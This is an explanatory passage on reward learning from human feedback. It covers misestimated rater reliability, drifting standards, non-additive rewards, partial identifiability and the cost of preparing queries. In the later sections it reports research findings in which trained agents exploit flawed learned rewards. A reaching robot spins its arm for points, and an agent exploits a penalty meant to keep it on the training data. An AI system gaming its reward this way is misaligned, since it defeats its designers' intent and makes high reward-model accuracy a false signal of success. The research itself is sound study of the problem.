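Asking fewer questions only helps if the learner infers the right reward from the answers. A learner that combines answers about clips with answers about whole journeys needs an estimate of how often people make mistakes at each level, and it usually assumes that both kinds of answer describe the same reward. Either the estimate or the assumption can be wrong, and collecting more labels does not always reveal the error.

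### When the learner trusts the wrong level

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* treats six kinds of feedback as choices, much as INQUIRE does with four. A learner can then update a single reward model with any kind of answer, but it still needs an estimate of how reliable people are when giving each kind.

Suppose a passenger is equally likely to be patient or hurried, and the system assumes, as in the earlier example, that people get 10% of clip comparisons and 2% of journey comparisons wrong. But this passenger gets 30% of journey comparisons wrong, because they have forgotten most of the drive by the end. The system multiplies the odds by 49 for each journey answer and by 9 for each clip answer. If it asks one question of each kind, its best guess always matches the journey answer, even when the clip answer disagrees, so it is right 70% of the time. With the clip answer alone,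 it would be right 90% of the time.

Overestimating the reliability of answers about journeys also distorts the choice of questions. The system calculates that a question about a journey will provide 0.859 bits and one about a clip 0.531, but at a 30% error rate the journey question provides only 0.119 bits. If the system maximises expected information per query, it will keep asking about journeys even though questions about clips would provide more information.

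Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this problem for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops (where a person chooses when a robot should halt). Simulated people gave feedback in small grid worlds. One learner always assumed a rationality coefficient of 1, while another first estimated the coefficient from 20 calibration answers, five for each of four known rewards. When the simulated people were very unreliable, the second learner did much better and nearly matched a learner that knew the true coefficient.

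Overestimating reliability did more harm than underestimating it. If a person mistakenly picks an option whose reward is 1 lower than the alternative's, that answer has a probability of 27% under the true reward when the assumed reliability coefficient is 1, but only 0.7% when it is 5. With the higher coefficient, a single mistake therefore counts as strong evidence against the true reward. If people never make mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever the coefficient. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. They advise designers who are unsure of the coefficient to err on the low side.

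That advice is less helpful when answers at two levels conflict. Halving both coefficients makes the learner more cautious but leaves their ratio unchanged, and the ratio determines which level prevails. Underestimating a reliable source's coefficient can also impair learning. In one simulation, the true coefficients were 10 for comparisons, 1 for stops and 0.1 for demonstrations. A default of 1 for all three undervalued comparisons, and using the correct values to choose questions made a large difference.

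The best kind of question also depended on how reliable the person was. When each person was equally reliable with every kind of feedback, demonstrations were most informative from reliable people and comparisons from unreliable ones. Someone giving a demonstration chooses among a huge number of options, and a careless choice will often reveal little. A well-chosen comparison leaves out the uninformative options. The most useful level could depend on the person in the same way, but the study varied the kind of feedback, not the level.

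Seven people then gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards. The controls were deliberately slippery to make demonstrating hard. The researchers calibrated on four rewards and tested on the fifth. Calibration helped with demonstrations, and it helped a lot when the learner could choose between asking for a comparison and asking for a demonstration. It made little difference for comparisons alone, because people answered those almost perfectly.

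A multi-level system could calibrate each level separately, but 20 answers give only a rough estimate. Someone with a 10% error rate has a 12% chance of making no mistakes in 20 answers. The best-fitting coefficient is then infinite, so a designer should cap it. Calibration also requires people to judge by a reward that is not their own, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in some settings. For plans, it would also have to cover people's errors in imagining how well the agent will carry out each plan.

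Repeating questions is another way to check reliability. If a person makes independent random errors at a rate e, they give the same answer twice with probability (1 − e)² + e². That is 96% for a 2% error rate, 82% for 10% and 58% for 30%. A few repeats at each level could therefore show that the passenger's journey answers are unreliable, even when the true reward is unknown. Repeats don't reveal a mistake that someone makes every time, and people who remember their first answer will look more reliable than they are.

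### Standards that drift during a session

A rationality coefficient also assumes that a person's standards stay the same. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined ratings from 50 people who watched agents learn a bowling game, a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Each person rated the agent continuously from −1 to 1, for five minutes in bowling and ten in each of the other games. Comparing stretches of three images by appearance, they found that nearly identical behaviour often received very different ratings at different times.

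They suggest that people reward any sign of trying at first and later expect progress. Their evidence is plots and matched clips, so it does not show how often ratings were inconsistent. Some of the changes in ratings may also have been reasonable. For example, searching an empty room a second time deserves a lower rating than searching it the first time, and three images cannot show which visit it was.

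Pref-GUIDE reduces the problem in three steps:

1. It compares ratings only within windows of ten consecutive stretches, or about five seconds. Each window provides 45 pairs.
2. It treats two ratings as equal if they differ by less than 5% of the scale.
3. It trains a reward model for each person, then lets all 50 models vote on each pair. The share of votes becomes the label.

With the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, the first two steps alone beat a model that predicted the raw ratings. With all 50 people, those two steps did slightly worse than that model in the treasure hunt. Voting did best in both groups, and in two games it beat rewards designed by experts.

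These remedies would remove some of the information a multi-level learner needs. A five-second window cannot show whether the second minute was better than the eighth, so the system would need separate questions about longer stretches. Voting, like learning a single reward, also assumes that people want roughly the same thing.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) handles changing standards by letting the rating categories change. Early in training, several categories separate different kinds of poor behaviour. As the agent improves, the system merges these and adds new ones at the top. The reward model learns only the order of the categories, so the designer does not have to decide how much better "good" is than "neutral". The researchers tested the changing categories with simulated ratings.

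In a separate study, eight people rated fixed sets of segments from one or both of two simulated robots, with 100 ratings per robot. They used between 4 and 12 categories and often gave different ratings to segments that earned similar rewards in the simulator. They reported an average workload of 2.05 on a 1-to-7 scale. This suggests that rating short segments is manageable but does not show how tiring it would be to judge whole episodes or explain choices for the same length of time.

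There is also little evidence on agreement at different levels. The error-marking study by Wu, Hu and colleagues and Bougie and Ichise's test of a beginner both found better agreement on coarser judgements, but neither coarse question required anyone to remember a long episode. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tried on people other than their authors, so better measurements would require new data.

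### When every step is good and the whole is bad

People can also answer accurately at both levels and still seem to contradict themselves. A passenger may approve of each of ten lane changes but dislike a journey that includes all ten. Most reward models score a journey by adding up the scores of its steps. If each lane change adds a point, the journey the passenger disliked gains ten points, but if each one subtracts a point, the car will avoid even necessary lane changes.

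There may be no choice of scores that works. For example, suppose a model writing an essay can open by arguing for or against a proposal, and can end either way. Every passage is well written, but a reader wants the ending to take the same side as the opening.

| Opening | Ending | Reader's value |
|---|---|---|
| For | For | 10 |
| Against | Against | 10 |
| For | Against | 2 |
| Against | For | 2 |

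The two consistent essays contain the same four passages as the two contradictory ones. If an essay's score is the sum of fixed scores for its passages, both pairs must have the same total, but the reader values the consistent pair at 20 and the contradictory pair at 4. When a reader always prefers a consistent essay to a contradictory one, the additive model that best fits an even mix of these comparisons gives all four essays the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each comparison.

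This makes it risky to estimate reliability and reward together. A learner that assumes an additive reward would estimate that this reader answers questions about whole essays at random, and would then ignore the only answers that show the assumption is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues themselves caution against treating all human behaviour as random error. If someone gives the same whole-essay answers when asked again but the summed scores fail to predict them, the designer should suspect the reward model before deciding that the person is unreliable.

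Some conflicts of this kind don't reflect what a person wants. People may judge an experience by its most intense moment. A journey whose four stages are worth 1, 1, 1 and 9 might then seem better than one whose four stages are worth 5 each, even though the first totals 12 and the second totals 20. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with this tendency. Calibration reduced the resulting errors, but a learner with an exact model of the bias often did much better. A designer must decide whether the extra weight given to the most intense moment reflects what the passenger values or distorts it.

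There are several ways to represent a real conflict:

- **Give the model a memory.** If the description of the ending includes the position taken in the opening, a sum can reward a matching pair. *Preference Transformer* lets the reward at each moment depend on earlier events.
- **Score the whole separately.** The total becomes Σ r(step) + g(whole), where g might penalise contradictions or a large number of lane changes. The system can learn r from judgements of steps, but it needs judgements of wholes to learn g. Because g arrives only at the end, the agent also has to work out which steps caused it.
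- **Require certain conditions.** A journey could earn credit only if it stays below a set number of lane changes. This suits firm rules but not gradual trade-offs.

Multiplying step scores or taking the lowest one is useful when one bad step spoils a solution, but both methods still give a high score when every step is good and only the combination is wrong.

A reward model may also fail to learn a combination that it could represent. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a simulated robot had to scratch a person's itch. A scratch counted only if the tool touched the right place, moved far enough from its previous point of contact and did not press too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to apply this rule, including those from the previous moment, but did not learn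 it from comparisons. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single input that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

### When more labels do not settle the reward

Different rewards can fit the same answers equally well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint. The rewards that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set. A new answer helps only if it rules out some of these rewards, so 1,000 comparisons can leave the set unchanged if every reward in it predicts the same answers. The same problem arises with Yan and Lipton's two readers, who agree about examples but prefer different arguments.

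Most methods pick one reward from the feasible set and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose that, after many questions about clips, it is still unclear whether a passenger mainly dislikes delay or traffic. The table gives the value of three routes in each case.

| Route | Mainly dislikes delay | Mainly dislikes traffic | Largest possible loss |
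|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Back roads | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ring road | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The loss is the number of points by which a route falls short of the best route for that passenger. A system that picks either reward arbitrarily will choose the motorway or the back roads and may lose 10 points. The ring road loses at most 4. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If a loss of 4 is acceptable, the system can stop asking for feedback, even though the reward is still uncertain. Otherwise, it can ask the passenger to compare a motorway journey with one on back roads, which would settle the choice.

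This lets a designer tell when another level is worth asking about, but it has drawbacks. If the system treats each preference as a firm constraint, one mistaken answer can rule out the true reward. Considering only the worst case also ignores how likely it is. If there is only a 1% chance that the passenger mainly dislikes traffic, the motorway has an expected value of 9.9 and the ring road only 6.99. Finding the worst-case choice may also be slow, depending on the task and the feedback.

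A reward model can also predict answers well for the wrong reasons. Tien and colleagues trained reward models for several simulated tasks, using 52,326 comparisons per task, which a program answered without error based on the true reward. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
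|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The training itself was not at fault. The learned rewards gave the failing agents higher scores than the successful ones.

The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the training data, fast movement went along with slightly higher reward, so the model gave it a small positive weight. To see how a small weight can cause this, suppose a model subtracts 1 point per centimetre from the target and adds 0.1 per unit of speed (the numbers are invented). If speeds in the training data range from 0 to 5, this error changes a score by at most 0.5 and rarely affects a comparison. But once the agent learns to spin at a speed of 200, it earns 20 points and no longer needs to approach the target.

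*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning (2024)* calls this kind of mistake reward confusion, which means learning to depend on accidental correlations in the training data. It is hard to catch with ordinary test questions because those questions usually come from the same data. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, adding errors to the answers made the agents perform much worse, but the reward models' test accuracy stayed high.

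The problem remained even when the researchers added comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour, which should help because anyone can see that a spinning arm is failing. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten new trajectories from the agent and compared them with each other and with the old ones. They compared every pair instead of selecting the most informative ones, so the experiment tested fresh data but not active querying. Penalising the agent for leaving the training data also failed, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty.

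Asking people for their reasons could rule out irrelevant features such as spinning speed, and removing such features did help the reaching robot. But reasons alone would not have corrected the feeding robot's mistake. In nearly all of its training examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was good, and the robot moved it past the mouth and behind the head. A person could have named the right feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but the system also needed examples of the spoon going too far. A designer should therefore train an agent and watch what it does before trusting a reward model's accuracy.

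### The cost of finding and preparing questions

Finding a good question takes time, and it is harder when the trajectories are longer. In their work on batches, Biyik and colleagues timed a system that constructed one comparison at a time by optimising both trajectories. Each comparison took an average of 36 seconds for a driving task and 146 seconds for a simulated swimmer. For a robot arm with seven controls and 19 time steps, the system had to choose at least 266 numbers per pair, and it could not produce questions in a reasonable time. These trajectories were all short, and constructing whole journeys this way would require a much larger search.

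Choosing ten questions at once cut the average wait to about three seconds per question. The person still waits about half a minute for each batch, but then answers ten questions without interruption. Several people with similar preferences can also share a batch. But the timing comparison favours batches, because the batch methods selected from 500,000 ready-made pairs while the other method built its own. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that updating the belief after every answer would be slow anyway.

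Their best method first keeps the 200 questions with the highest information gain. It then builds a batch by adding one question at a time, favouring those that are both informative and unlike the questions already chosen. For two questions with information scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, a simple version of the batch score is

q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²).

Suppose two questions about merging each score 0.8 and have a similarity of 0.95. As a pair, they score 0.04. Replacing one with a question about speed that scores only 0.5, but has a similarity of 0.1 to the remaining question, raises the pair's score to 0.16. In simulation, this method learned better than the other batch methods on four of five tasks.

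Because batches need more questions overall, Biyik and colleagues suggest using small batches early, when each answer changes the belief most, and larger ones later. In a multi-level system, a batch could contain questions about unrelated parts of the reward.

Ten people also taught the system by answering 150 questions for each of two tasks. About 70 questions were enough for sensible driving and 100 for tossing an object into a basket. The study used a simpler batch method with volume removal, even though that score tends to favor nearly identical options. It did not compare batches with random or one-at-a-time questions, so it shows that people can teach a system in batches but not how much effort batches save.

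Someone also has to supply the features, goals or categories that the questions refer to. Biyik and colleagues designed their features by hand. Leaving one out can sharply reduce performance. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the feeding robot's reward model, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing that information, so the drop came from the reward model's missing inputs.

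Counts of queries or minutes rarely include this preparation. If an engineer spends ten hours defining features and a multi-level method then saves each user 20 minutes, the method saves time overall only after 30 users. A household robot that has to learn one family's habits may never reach that number, while a car manufacturer could reach it in a day.
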